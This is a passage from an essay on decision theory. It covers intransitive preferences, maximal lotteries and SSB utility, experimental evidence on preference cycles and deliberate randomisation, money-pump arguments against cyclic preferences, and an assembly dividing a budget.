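4. Since the menu is closed and bounded, some lottery belongs to K(y) for every y at once. No lottery on the menu is preferred to it.

The argument uses mixtures in its second step, but a menu of three separate options in a cycle contains none.

An optimum on each menu is of little use if her choices from different menus are inconsistent with one another. Let S(X) be the set of lotteries she is willing to choose from menu X. Contraction consistency means that a lottery chosen from a menu is also chosen from any smaller menu that still contains it: S(X) ∩ Y ⊆ S(X ∩ Y). Expansion consistency means that a lottery chosen from each of two menus is also chosen from conv(X ∪ Y), the menu formed by merging them and adding all mixtures: S(X) ∩ S(Y) ⊆ S(conv(X ∪ Y)). Brandl and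 Brandt show that choices from convex menus meet both requirements exactly when they are the maximal elements of some continuous and convex preference relation. (They also assume that S varies continuously with the menu, and that from the mixtures of two lotteries she either chooses one of the two or is willing to take any mixture.) Amartya Sen proved the corresponding result in 1971 for finite menus without mixtures, where preferences must be free of cycles.

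Her choices still don't meet a stricter standard that many economists use. In Brandt's example the lottery (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) ties with b, so she is willing to take either when the menu contains only these two and their mixtures. On the full menu she takes the lottery but refuses b, because a beats b. A person who maximised a score would never do this, because if two options tie and one is best, the other is best too. Contraction and expansion consistency allow this pattern, and it seems harmless, since only the larger menu gives her a reason to reject b.

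### Preferring the more probable winner

A person who counts wins prefers whichever of two gambles is more likely to give the better outcome, which exposes her to the Steinhaus–Trybuła paradox. Brandl and Brandt illustrate it with four outcomes, a, b, c and d from best to worst, and three gambles:

- p gives c for certain
- q gives a with probability 2/5 and d with probability 3/5
- r gives b with probability 3/5 and d with probability 2/5

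Gamble p beats q when q yields d and loses when q yields a, so its margin is 3/5 − 2/5 = 1/5. Gamble q beats r when q yields a and loses when q yields d and r yields b, so its margin is 2/5 − (3/5 × 3/5) = 1/25. Gamble r beats p when r yields b and loses when r yields d, so its margin is also 1/5.

By the rule for three-option cycles, the weights of p, q and r are in the ratio 1/25 : 1/5 : 1/5, so the maximal lottery is (1/11, 5/11, 5/11). Gamble p gets little weight because q and r nearly tie. Under this lottery, she would receive a with probability 2/11, b with 3/11, c with 1/11 and d with 5/11. The lottery ties with p, which always gives c, because it gives something better than c with probability 5/11 and something worse with probability 5/11. Similar sums show that it also ties with q and r. Comparing gambles this way can produce a cycle only when there are at least four outcomes.

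Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, describe a case where it is reasonable to care only about winning. A fund manager rewards the broker whose portfolio earns the most over a year. Portfolio A earns $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise, B earns $3 million for certain, and C earns $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 5/9. A broker who assumed transitivity would wrongly choose A over C based on the first two comparisons, even though C is more likely to win. The margins are 1/3, 1/3 and 1/9, so the maximal lottery is A with probability 3/7, B with 1/7 and C with 3/7. Caring only about winning is harder to defend when the reward is the money itself.

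### Regret

Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982, gives φ a psychological meaning. A person who gets x when her other choice would have given her y feels regret if y is better and rejoices if y is worse. She anticipates these feelings when she chooses, and φ(x, y) measures the net advantage of choosing x over y, including them. Brandl and Brandt note that regret theory and SSB utility are the same theory for gambles with statistically independent outcomes.

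The rule of preferring the more probable winner is a special case. *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner* (Blavatskyy, 2006) gives axioms for it. Blavatskyy adds "fanning-in", a condition on how her indifference curves change slope, to solvability (a continuity condition), convexity and symmetry. The resulting φ has the form used in regret theory, with a liking for wins in place of the aversion to regret. It depends only on the order of the outcomes, so all gaps between them count the same, whereas in standard regret theory large gaps count more than in proportion to their size.

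An example from a survey by Fishburn shows how much this matters. Four states of the world are equally likely, and the person chooses among four acts, each of which pays a prize that depends on the state:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| f₂ | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| f₃ | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
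| f₄ | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

Act f₁ pays $1,000 more than f₂ in three states and $3,000 less in the fourth. A person who prefers whichever act pays more in most states prefers f₁ to f₂ and, by the same reasoning, f₂ to f₃, f₃ to f₄ and f₄ to f₁. If one regret of $3,000 matters more to the person than three of $1,000, this cycle reverses. Someone who weighs differences in payoff in proportion to their size is indifferent among all four acts.

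### An act that is better in every state

Fishburn's four acts offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they are identical as lotteries. SSB utility depends only on probabilities, and any lottery ties with itself, so the theory must treat the four acts as equally good. A person who considers which prize each act gives in each state may well disagree.

The conflict is worse when the outcomes themselves form a cycle. Suppose she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and three states are equally likely. Act f gives her A, B and C in the first, second and third states, and act g gives her B, C and A. She prefers f's outcome in every state, because she gets A rather than B in the first, B rather than C in the second, and C rather than A in the third. Yet each act gives A, B and C with probability 1/3, so both are the same lottery p, and φ(p, p) = 0. She is therefore indifferent between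 them under SSB utility, which violates dominance, the principle that one should prefer an act whose outcome is better in every state.

Fishburn and LaValle (1987), in *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty*, offer a version of the theory that avoids this. It compares the two acts within each state and then averages over the states, so that f ≻ g exactly when

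Σₛ π(s) φ(f(s), g(s)) > 0,

where π(s) is the probability of state s. (Their general formula has an integral in place of the sum.) With the margins from Brandt's example, f beats g by ⅓(1 + 1/3 + 2/3) = 2/3. This version also respects independence in its same-coin form, because a component that both acts share is only ever compared with itself.

But suppose a third act, h, gives C, A and B in the three states. Then in every state f is better than g, g is better than h, and h is better than f. If the person obeys dominance, her preferences form a cycle among three acts that give her the same outcomes with the same probabilities. So under any theory, a person with cyclic preferences over outcomes cannot both obey dominance and treat such acts alike.

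The state-by-state verdict seems better when both acts depend on the same events. If φ(A, B) records that she would rather have A than B, and B is the only thing she could have had instead of A, then comparing A with C seems irrelevant. This reason is weaker if she will never find out what the other act would have given her.

The optimum largely survives. Fishburn and LaValle let an act assign a lottery to each state, with separate draws for different acts. Suppose an act assigns the same lottery p* to every state, where p* is maximal over the outcomes. Its margin over any other act g in state s is φ(p*, g(s)), which is never negative, so no act beats it. The same act is also maximal under SSB utility.

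But how she randomises now matters. Suppose she takes a, b or c when a roulette ball lands in sectors with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 respectively. This gives her the maximal lottery. But if the menu also includes an act that pays c, a and b on those same sectors, she prefers its outcome to hers on every sector. She needs a separate wheel that no alternative depends on. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses by rolling a die must not let her opponent see the roll.

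### Do people have preference cycles?

*Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory* (Fishburn, 1991) surveys a long dispute over whether cycles reflect reasoned comparison or only careless answers and faulty experiments. A 1954 experiment by Kenneth May shows how a thoughtful person could arrive at a cycle. He asked 62 college students to compare three imaginary marriage partners in pairs. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off; the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor; and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. The first beats the second on intelligence and money, the second beats the third on intelligence and looks, and the third beats the first on money and looks. A student who prefers whichever partner is better on more attributes therefore has a cycle with equal margins. Her optimum, the maximal lottery, gives each partner a probability of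 one third, though few people would act on it.

In 1969, Amos Tversky presented participants with ten pairs of gambles, twenty times each, separated by decoy questions. He reported that a significant number of people cycled. He had chosen the participants by testing 22 people and keeping the eight whose answers were most intransitive, and not all eight cycled in the main experiment. Participants often answered the same question differently on different occasions, which started an argument about noise that has lasted for decades.

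An observed cycle of choices need not come from a cyclic preference. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, gives the standard illustration. Suppose a person ranks X above Y above Z on a third of occasions, Y above Z above X on another third, and Z above X above Y on the rest. Her preferences are transitive on every occasion, but over many trials she chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X two thirds of the time each.

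Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober therefore proposed in 2011 to test a different condition, the triangle inequality, which requires the three choice probabilities P(X over Y), P(Y over Z) and P(Z over X) to add up to between 1 and 2. Any mixture of transitive rankings satisfies it, but Birnbaum objects that random errors can produce a violation even when a person's true preferences are transitive. If a person always ranks X above Y above Z, but errs 10 per cent of the time on the first two pairs and 30 per cent on the last, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, which add up to 2.1. He also shows that a person can satisfy the inequality even when two thirds of her true preference patterns are cyclic. He proposes asking each question twice in a short session and treating reversals as errors. An error rate of 10 per cent should produce reversals 18 per cent of the time. Once the error rates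 are estimated, one can work out how common each true pattern must be.

Butler and Pogrebna designed gambles to elicit cyclic choices, using the Steinhaus–Trybuła paradox as a guide. They gave 100 students at the University of Warwick eleven sets of three gambles, asked about every pair twice, and paid each student according to one randomly chosen answer. Every student gave at least one cyclic pattern of answers. Excluding a control set, 26.5 per cent of the patterns were cyclic. In the set that produced the most cycles, X paid £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise, Y paid £10 for certain, and Z paid £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise. For this set, 59 per cent of the patterns were cyclic, about twice the maximum of 30 per cent that people could produce if their rankings were always transitive but changed randomly.

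A person who prefers the more probable winner would choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. The most common pattern in these cycles was the reverse, Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, and across the ten sets the reverse cycles outnumbered the others by 19 to 7. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the claim that people prefer the more probable winner than for it, although Brandl and Brandt cite it in support.

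Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, reaches the same conclusion. After allowing for errors, he finds convincing evidence of cycles in three of the eleven sets, all in the reverse direction, and estimates that 34 to 51 per cent of students have truly cyclic preferences in those sets. The highest estimate, for X, Y and Z, is the least secure because his model fits that set badly, while it fits the other two well. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors*, replied that the reanalysis generally supports the original evidence, and that he and Pogrebna had not committed to a direction.

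Birnbaum then asked 22 people to make each choice 60 times over 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time, and fourteen showed evidence of changing their true preferences between sessions. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, address the noise problem by using response times as well as choices. In two datasets they find violations of transitivity that no model of noise around transitive preferences can explain.

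So a minority of people seem to have preference cycles, at least among carefully chosen gambles. It is much less clear which φ they have. Birnbaum notes that regret theory predicts cycles in the reverse direction, which is the direction Butler and Pogrebna's students mostly showed. Yet *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that earlier experiments tested for the cycles regret theory predicts and did not find them.

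### Do people choose mixtures?

A person with a cycle might still refuse to randomise, so evidence of cycles is not evidence that people choose maximal lotteries. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) found that many people do randomise on purpose. They asked 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, the same question three times in a row, and told them they were doing so. The students knew that only one of their answers would count for payment, so choosing one gamble twice and the other once was a way of taking a lottery over the two. Seventy-one per cent of the students varied their answers at least once. They did so almost only where neither gamble was clearly better, as in a choice between a gamble paying 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens with equal probability and one paying 16, 16, 94 or 94.

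Noise is unlikely to explain why people vary their answers when the repetitions come one after another. Of the students who varied their answers, 79 per cent said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, often to hedge or diversify. When Agranov and Ortoleva offered a coin flip between the two gambles for a fee of one token (five cents), 29 per cent bought it at least once. In a short follow-up with stakes ten times as high, half the participants still varied their answers.

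*Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicates the main finding and reports that neither task difficulty nor mental load explains it. People randomise when conspicuous features of the gambles conflict, such as the probabilities of the best and worst outcomes. Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, is more sceptical that people want to mix. In an experiment designed to separate the possible explanations, stochastic choice accounts for most of the mixtures people choose, and a taste for mixing accounts for only a small share.

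This behaviour is a problem for SSB utility and doesn't count in favour of the maximal lottery, because each choice involved only two gambles. If a person prefers p to q, then p beats an even mixture of the two by ½φ(p, q), so she should take p. If she is indifferent, a mixture is exactly as good as either gamble, so she should not pay for a coin flip. The convexity axiom rules out strictly preferring a mixture to both of its components, so the students who bought the coin flip violated it, unless they made a mistake. Agranov and Ortoleva explain such behaviour with a theory in which a cautious person evaluates each gamble by the most pessimistic of several utility functions, so mixing can improve on both components.

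A proper test would find people whose preferences cycle over three gambles, then offer them all three together with a randomising device. According to SSB utility, they should mix all three rather than just two. Butler and Pogrebna came close by also asking their students to rank each set of three, but ranking did not let them choose a mixture. To determine payment, the experimenters drew two of the three gambles and played whichever the student had ranked higher. A student with cyclic preferences therefore had to go against one of her pairwise preferences, and it makes sense to give up the weakest.

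In the set with X, Y and Z, 71.5 per cent of answers favoured Y over X, 73 per cent X over Z and 64.5 per cent Z over Y. If larger majorities indicate stronger preferences, the preference to give up is Z over Y, which leaves the ranking Y, X, Z. The students ranked Y first 48.5 per cent of the time, X 34 per cent and Z 17.5 per cent. In the ranking, they reversed 97 of the 129 answers that had favoured Z over Y in the pair.

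Butler and Pogrebna take such reversals as a sign that preferences depend on the menu, which may be true of some students. But about 100 of the 129 answers belonged to reverse cycles, and anyone with that cycle has to reverse at least one of her pairwise choices when she ranks all three gambles. People with stable cyclic preferences would be expected to give these rankings when the experimenters did not allow them to mix.

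## A trader offered a series of swaps

A person with a preference cycle has to give up one of her preferences if she must rank all the options. If a dealer instead offers her one swap at a time, she can keep them all, and he may be able to charge her for a series of swaps that returns her to the option she started with. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example in 1955, about a choice among three academic posts, and credited it to Norman Dalkey. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022), a short book that uses examples of this kind to defend expected utility theory, dates the name "money pump" to 1965.

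### How the pump works

Suppose a trader holds A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

1. The dealer offers her C in exchange for A. She prefers C, so she accepts.
2. He offers her B in exchange for C. She prefers B, so she accepts.
3. He offers her A in exchange for B and a small fee. She prefers A to B by more than the fee, so she accepts.
4. She holds A again and has less money, although she could have kept A for free by refusing the first swap.

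Step 3 assumes that anyone who prefers A to B will pay at least a small amount to swap B for A. In the examples below, each preference in the cycle has strength 1 and money counts linearly on the same scale, so φ(x − m, y − n) = φ(x, y) − m + n. She therefore accepts any fee below 1 for a swap to an option she prefers.

According to the argument, her preferences are irrational because they lead her to pay for what she could have kept. Gustafsson adds that she must know the whole series of offers in advance, since losing money to a better-informed dealer is not a sign of irrationality.

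### Offering every mixture at once

Fishburn objected in 1991 that the money pump "applies transitive thinking to an intransitive world". Brandl and Brandt, who quote the remark, take the transitive thinking to be the use of money. This objection is not very strong, because the trader herself prefers having A to having A and less money, so the result is a loss by her own standard.

Brandl and Brandt's better reply is that the dealer never lets the trader choose from the whole menu, but splits it into parts that leave out most of the mixtures. If she could choose from all mixtures of A, B and C, she would pick the maximal lottery and have no reason to exchange it later. If her preferences between A, B and C are equally strong, this lottery is an even three-way mix and ties with everything on the menu, so she refuses any swap that carries a fee.

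This reply works if the mixture never resolves into a single option. An investor who divides a fund equally among three assets, for example, can hold all three indefinitely. The reply also works for a lottery if she must keep whatever she draws. But it fails if she may trade after the draw. If she draws A, she still prefers C to A, so the dealer can begin at step 1.

Even an undrawn mixture is safe only against the original options. Suppose the dealer offers her A and a bonus of 0.1 in exchange for the mixture. The mixture ties with A, so she accepts for the bonus. She then pays 0.9 to exchange A for C, which she prefers by 1. Finally, the dealer offers her the mixture and another 0.1 in exchange for C, and she accepts because these also tie. She has her mixture back and is 0.7 poorer. The dealer can do this because her indifference is not transitive. She could fairly answer that she would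 have chosen differently if A with a bonus had been available when she chose the mixture, but this means she needs to see everything the dealer will ever offer before she makes her first choice.

### One lottery over whole plans

If she does know the whole series of offers, she can treat each plan for responding to them as an option and find the maximal lottery over plans. The following worked illustration charges 0.1 for each of the three swaps, from A to C to B and back to A. If she refuses an offer, trading ends. She has four plans, which leave her with A, C − 0.1, B − 0.2 or A − 0.3. Their margins combine the strength of the preference with the difference in fees:

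| φ(row, column) | A | C − 0.1 | B − 0.2 | A − 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| C − 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | 1.2 |
| B − 0.2 | −1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| A − 0.3 | −0.3 | −1.2 | 0.9 | 0 |

The maximal lottery is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0). Its margins are:

- against A: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × (−1.2) = 0
- against C − 0.1: 0.3 × (−0.9) + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0
- against B − 0.2: 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.4 × (−0.9) = 0
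- against A − 0.3: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.3 × (−0.9) = 0.3

The trader never completes the loop, because the lottery gives that plan probability zero. She pays the dealer 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.10 on average and gets a mixture of A, C and B in return. If that mixture were free, she would prefer it to A by 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, which equals her average payment. As long as each swap costs less than 1, the lottery leaves out the full loop and she pays one fee on average.

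All this requires her to carry out whichever plan she draws, but every plan in the lottery has her turn down a swap that she prefers by 0.9 to keeping what she has. If the plan is to keep A, she would rather have C − 0.1. If it is to stop at C, she would rather go on to B, and if it is to stop at B, she would rather pay once more for A.

### Choosing in stages

So far she has chosen once, at the start. *Context-Dependent Choice with Nonlinear and Nontransitive Preferences* (LaValle and Fishburn, 1988) compares this with choosing in stages, where an agent first chooses a set of options and then an option from that set, as when a scientist picks an experiment and later acts on the result. The agent can randomise at both stages. A holistic agent treats the problem as a single choice, while naive and sophisticated agents choose in sequence. All three procedures always have a solution. The solutions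 coincide if preferences are transitive, but otherwise they can differ radically.

The swaps show how large the difference between naive and sophisticated agents can be. As the terms are usually used, a naive agent picks the plan that looks best now, without asking whether she will stick to it, and picks again at the next stage. A sophisticated agent predicts her later choices and takes them into account by using backward induction, which starts from the last choice and works back to the first.

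A naive trader draws from (0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0) and so makes the first swap with probability 0.7. She now holds C − 0.1, and the remaining plans form a new cycle. Its maximal lottery gives C − 0.1, B − 0.2 and A − 0.3 probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. She draws again and makes the second swap with probability 0.7. If she does, she holds B − 0.2 and takes the only alternative left, A − 0.3. She therefore completes the loop 49 per cent of the time.

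A sophisticated trader starts from the last swap and sees that she would accept it. Going on from C − 0.1 would therefore leave her with A − 0.3, which is worse, so she would stop at C. The first swap is then a choice between A and C − 0.1, and she accepts it. The table adds a myopic trader, who treats each offer as if it were the only one:

| Procedure | A | C − 0.1 | B − 0.2 | A − 0.3 | Average payment |
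|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Sophisticated | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Naive | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Myopic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Now suppose her preferences came from scores of 0 for A, 1 for C and 2 for B. All four traders would then make two swaps and stop at B − 0.2. The plan that scores highest at the start still scores highest when she reconsiders, so neither looking ahead nor reconsidering changes the outcome.

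LaValle and Fishburn think a theory of rational choice should not exclude cyclic preferences, because intelligent people and groups so often have good reasons for them. Yet they rightly accept that the agreement between the procedures is an argument for transitivity. The comparison function φ determines the best lottery from a given menu, but not whether the trader's menu is the four plans or the two options in front of her. An agent with transitive preferences does not need to settle that question. LaValle and Fishburn also note that the agreement does not require full expected utility theory, since it holds for transitive preferences that violate the independence axiom.

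The holistic trader does better than the sophisticated one only in that no plan beats her lottery, whereas B − 0.2 beats the sophisticated trader's C − 0.1 by 0.9. But the lottery ties with C − 0.1, as it does with every plan in its support, so the sophisticated trader would pay nothing for a way to commit herself to it. A trader who knew that she was naive would pay up to 0.147, because the lottery beats the naive outcome by 0.49 × 0.3.

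### Pumps that foresight does not stop

The sophisticated trader pays for one swap and keeps what she bought, so the dealer has not pumped her. Frederic Schick made this reply in 1986, writing that a person who sees what is coming "need not act as if he wore blinders". Many philosophers accepted it until *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) described a pump that works against a trader who uses backward induction.

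In his version there are exactly three rounds, and the dealer is persistent: if she refuses an offer, he repeats it in the next round. He offers her C if she holds A, B if she holds C, and A for a fee if she holds B. Working backwards, she will accept whatever he offers in round three, so she will end with C if she enters that round with A, with B if she enters with C, and with A minus the fee if she enters with B. In round two, she will therefore accept C if she holds A, because this leads to B rather than C. If she holds C, she will accept B, because this leads to A minus the fee rather than B. She starts round one with A, so refusing leads to B and accepting leads to A minus the fee. She prefers the latter, so she makes all three swaps and pays a fee to end with what she had at the start.

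The weak point of this reasoning is her assumption that she would choose rationally after refusing the first offer, although refusing would itself have been irrational. Someone who has just made one mistake might expect to make another. Rabinowicz thought his pump was too short for this to matter, since she would have evidence of earlier mistakes only at the final choice. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, points out that this is wrong, because a trader who has refused the first offer already has such evidence in round two.

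Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, avoids the difficulty with a different series. The trader starts with A, and the dealer offers her B for A, then C for B, and then A plus a bonus for C. The bonus is small enough that she still prefers C to A with the bonus, so she would refuse the last swap and end with C. Foreseeing this, she would refuse the second swap because she prefers B to C, and she refuses the first because she prefers A to B. She keeps A and misses a free bonus. Each refusal ends the trading, so she never has to predict her behaviour after a mistake.

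But she has lost nothing she had. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson argues that missing a sure gain is not a sign of irrationality, because it can happen to anyone. For example, a trader might receive an endless series of offers that each add to her money, but have to return everything and pay a penalty if she accepts them all. Wherever she stops, she could have had more by stopping later. Yet her only preference is for more money over less, which is not irrational.

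*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) turns the missed gain into a loss. The trader holds A, and accepting any offer ends the trading. The dealer first offers to let her pay a fee and keep A. If she refuses, he offers B for A, and if she refuses that, C for A. She would accept C at the last offer, so at the second she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first offer she is therefore choosing between A minus the fee and B, and she pays because she prefers A minus the fee. If each preference has a strength of 1, the dealer can charge her any fee below 1 to keep what she already had.

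The proof requires the trader to have only limited trust in her own future rationality. Suppose that refusing the first offer were rational. She would then reach the second offer still rational and still confident in her rationality. If refusing the second offer were also rational, she would expect to take C. But she prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer is not rational and she would take B. Since she prefers A minus the fee to B, refusing the first offer cannot have been rational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that the dealer can extend the series to longer cycles. If a difference of one cent never outweighs her preferences, he can also make the series long enough to extract over a million dollars.

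Being able to randomise does not help her, because each offer is a choice between only two things. Starting with the maximal lottery does not help her either. For example, suppose she holds the equal mixture of A, B and C. The dealer offers to let her keep it for a fee of 0.1. If she refuses, he offers to swap it for C and charge her 0.2. If she refuses that too, he offers to swap it for A and pay her 0.1. She would accept the last offer, because A + 0.1 beats the mixture by 0.1. She would therefore accept the second, because C − 0.2 beats A + 0.1 by 0.7. So she pays the first fee of 0.1, because the mixture less 0.1 beats C − 0.2 by 0.1.

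### A pump that needs no prediction

Dougherty's argument doesn't use backward induction. His trader, Jones, starts with a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry and vanilla to chocolate. The dealer offers her a pint of strawberry for her vanilla and some money, then chocolate for strawberry, and then vanilla for chocolate. Accepting any one offer gets her a pint she likes better than the one she gives up, whatever she does about the other two. Dougherty checks this for all eight combinations of answers. Accepting is therefore the dominant choice every time, and Jones ends with a pint of each flavor, as she began, but less money.

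Dougherty says this requires two assumptions. Her preference between two pints must not depend on what else is in the freezer, and her answer to one offer must not influence her answers to the others. If accepting the first swap caused her to accept the rest, and refusing it caused her to refuse the rest, she would do better to refuse it. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt that he can guarantee the second assumption by stipulating that her preferences stay fixed and that she acts only on them, because a bad choice now might still damage her rationality later.

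The first assumption fails for an agent who follows SSB utility and treats the three pints as a mixture in equal shares. That mixture is the maximal lottery and ties with any other mixture of the three, so she will not pay to replace the vanilla with a second pint of strawberry. Dougherty concedes that his argument does not apply to such preferences. His pump therefore does not defeat the divided-good version of Brandl and Brandt's reply, though the offers with bonuses and fees described above do.

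The pumps differ in what their defenders must assume beyond a stable preference cycle:

| Pump | Result for the trader | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pays for A | She ignores later offers |
| Persistent dealer | Pays for A | She trusts her rationality even after a mistake |
| Centipede | Misses a bonus | Missing a sure gain is irrational |
| Dougherty's | Pays for her original bundle | The value of a swap does not depend on other holdings, and her answers do not influence one another |
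| Fee first | Pays for A | She trusts her rationality after rational choices, and past offers don't matter |

### Selling her the lottery she already has

Gustafsson also has two pumps that start from a lottery, which makes them especially relevant to an agent whose optimum is a lottery. He aims the first at traders who avoid any choice that might lead them to an outcome they would have rejected at the start. In this section's numbers, a trader holds an undrawn lottery that gives A, B and C probability 1/3 each. She knows that after the draw the dealer will offer her, for 0.2, the option she prefers to the one she has drawn. She will accept whatever she draws, so she expects to end with the same lottery less 0.2. If the dealer offers before the draw to end all trading for 0.1, she accepts, and so pays to keep a lottery she already owned in order to protect herself against her own later choices.

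The other pump exploits the failure of independence. In the cycle she prefers A to B, but she prefers an even chance of B or C to an even chance of A or C by 1/4. Suppose she holds the even chance of B or C, and knows that if it yields B the dealer will offer her A for B. Since she would accept, she really has an even chance of A or C. She will therefore pay anything below 1/4 to end trading and keep the even chance of B or C. This pump works against anyone who has such a pair of preferences, including people whose preferences are transitive. So a transitive agent who violates independence can still be pumped if a chance event occurs between her choices, despite the agreement that LaValle and Fishburn found between procedures. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) have since built a pump against ambiguity aversion, a preference for known over unknown probabilities. Like this one, it does not assume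 that an agent will choose rationally after choosing irrationally.

Fishburn and LaValle's 1987 version of the theory, which compares acts state by state, avoids both pumps. A trader who follows it sees that swapping B for A gives her something better if B comes up and the same thing if C does, so she will not pay to prevent the swap. She also will not pay to prevent a swap after the three-way draw, because in every state it gives her something she prefers by 0.8 after the fee. She does pay 0.2 for that swap, and her chances of A, B and C are the same as before. Whether the dealer has exploited her depends on whether only the probabilities matter, which the two versions of the theory disagree about.

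### Sticking to a plan

A trader who could carry out a plan regardless of her later preferences would be safe from every pump described here. She would decide to refuse all offers, or to follow the lottery over plans, and then stick to that decision. Edward McClennen called this "resolute choice" and recommended it over sophistication.

According to Rabinowicz, a resolute trader with cyclic preferences needs a rational plan to stick to. He calls a cycle benign if there is a rational choice when all its members are available together, and vicious if there isn't, so a trader with a vicious cycle has no such plan. When mixtures are available, the maximal lottery makes every cycle benign, because it is a reasonable choice from the whole set. Its contribution to the debate seems to be that it gives her a plan to adopt. It doesn't give her a reason to keep following the plan when she would rather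 do something else.

Gustafsson argues that no account of resoluteness answers the second question. If the trader acts against her preference when she chooses, she is irrational, since that preference already reflects everything she cares about. If she changes her preferences when she adopts the plan, she avoids the problem only by giving up her cyclic preferences, which concedes the argument. If adopting the plan makes deviating impossible, she has an option the original series lacked, and the dealer could make it too expensive to use. A binding lottery is an option of this kind, and the trader who pays 0.1 to end trading is in effect buying one.

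She might instead care about keeping to her plan, or about not having been money-pumped, so that paying a fee and ending up with A is worse if she could have had A for free. Gustafsson replies that by the time this matters the chance to keep A is gone, and that it is irrational to care about a sunk cost for its own sake. This is his weakest step, because many people care whether they keep their resolutions, and he admits that restricting what someone may rationally care about goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice.

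Arif Ahmed defends cyclic preferences in *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2017). According to its abstract on PhilArchive, he proposes a general approach to sequential choice that makes such preferences immune to the newer pumps. Gustafsson discusses one defence of this type, self-regulation, under which an agent avoids any choice that might lead to an outcome she would have rejected in a direct choice among all her plans. She would therefore refuse to pay the fee in the upfront pump. Gustafsson replies that the proof above still applies to her, because it does not depend on how she ranks whole plans. He also replies with the three-way lottery pump, where accepting and refusing both lead to outcomes she would have rejected, so the rule does not exclude either.

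Rabinowicz accepts that a dealer can exploit a trader who has foresight but denies that this proves her preferences irrational. He suggests that rationality applies to each action at the time of acting, so a series of rational actions can add up to a bad result. He compares her with someone who expects to change her probabilities in a way she does not now endorse. A persistent bookmaker can arrange bets that guarantee such a person a loss, and Rabinowicz uses the comparison to question whether this kind of vulnerability must be a fault.

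Gustafsson needs two principles to close this gap. The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. The second is that if certain preferences would force someone to act irrationally in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, because being rational should not depend on luck. The second principle divides him from Brandl and Brandt, who object that the dealer gets his result only by withholding the mixtures, and that a trader who can always choose from the full menu may never meet such a dealer. For Gustafsson, it is enough that she could meet one. He adds that he does not mean to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects.

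## An assembly dividing a budget

Whether or not a preference cycle makes one person irrational, a group can have one even if none of its members does. Brandl and Brandt give an example in which 100 delegates have to divide a country's tax budget between education, transport, health and the military. Four parties have each put forward a proposal:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
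| Transport | 30% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Health | 20% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Military | 10% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

From best to worst, 25 delegates rank the proposals A, B, C, D; 20 rank them B, A, C, D; 45 rank them C, A, D, B; and 10 rank them D, B, C, A. Let φ(x, y) be the number of delegates who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. For instance, 70 delegates prefer A to B and 30 prefer B to A, so φ(A, B) = 40. The full table is:

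| φ(row, column) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 | −10 | 80 |
| B | −40 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| C | 10 | −10 | 0 | 80 |
| D | −80 | 10 | −80 | 0 |

A majority of delegates prefers proposal A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. Proposal D loses heavily to both A and C. So whichever proposal the assembly adopts, most delegates would prefer another.

### The budget that no proposal beats

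Proposals A, B and C form a three-option cycle, so each gets weight in proportion to the margin between the other two: 10 for A, 10 for B and 40 for C. The maximal lottery is therefore 1/6 A + 1/6 B + 2/3 C. It ties with each of A, B and C and beats D by 1/6 × 80 − 1/6 × 10 + 2/3 × 80 = 65, so D gets no weight.

Since money is divisible, the assembly can mix the three proposals in these proportions instead of drawing lots. Education then gets 25 per cent of the budget, transport 26.7, health 30 and the military 18.3.

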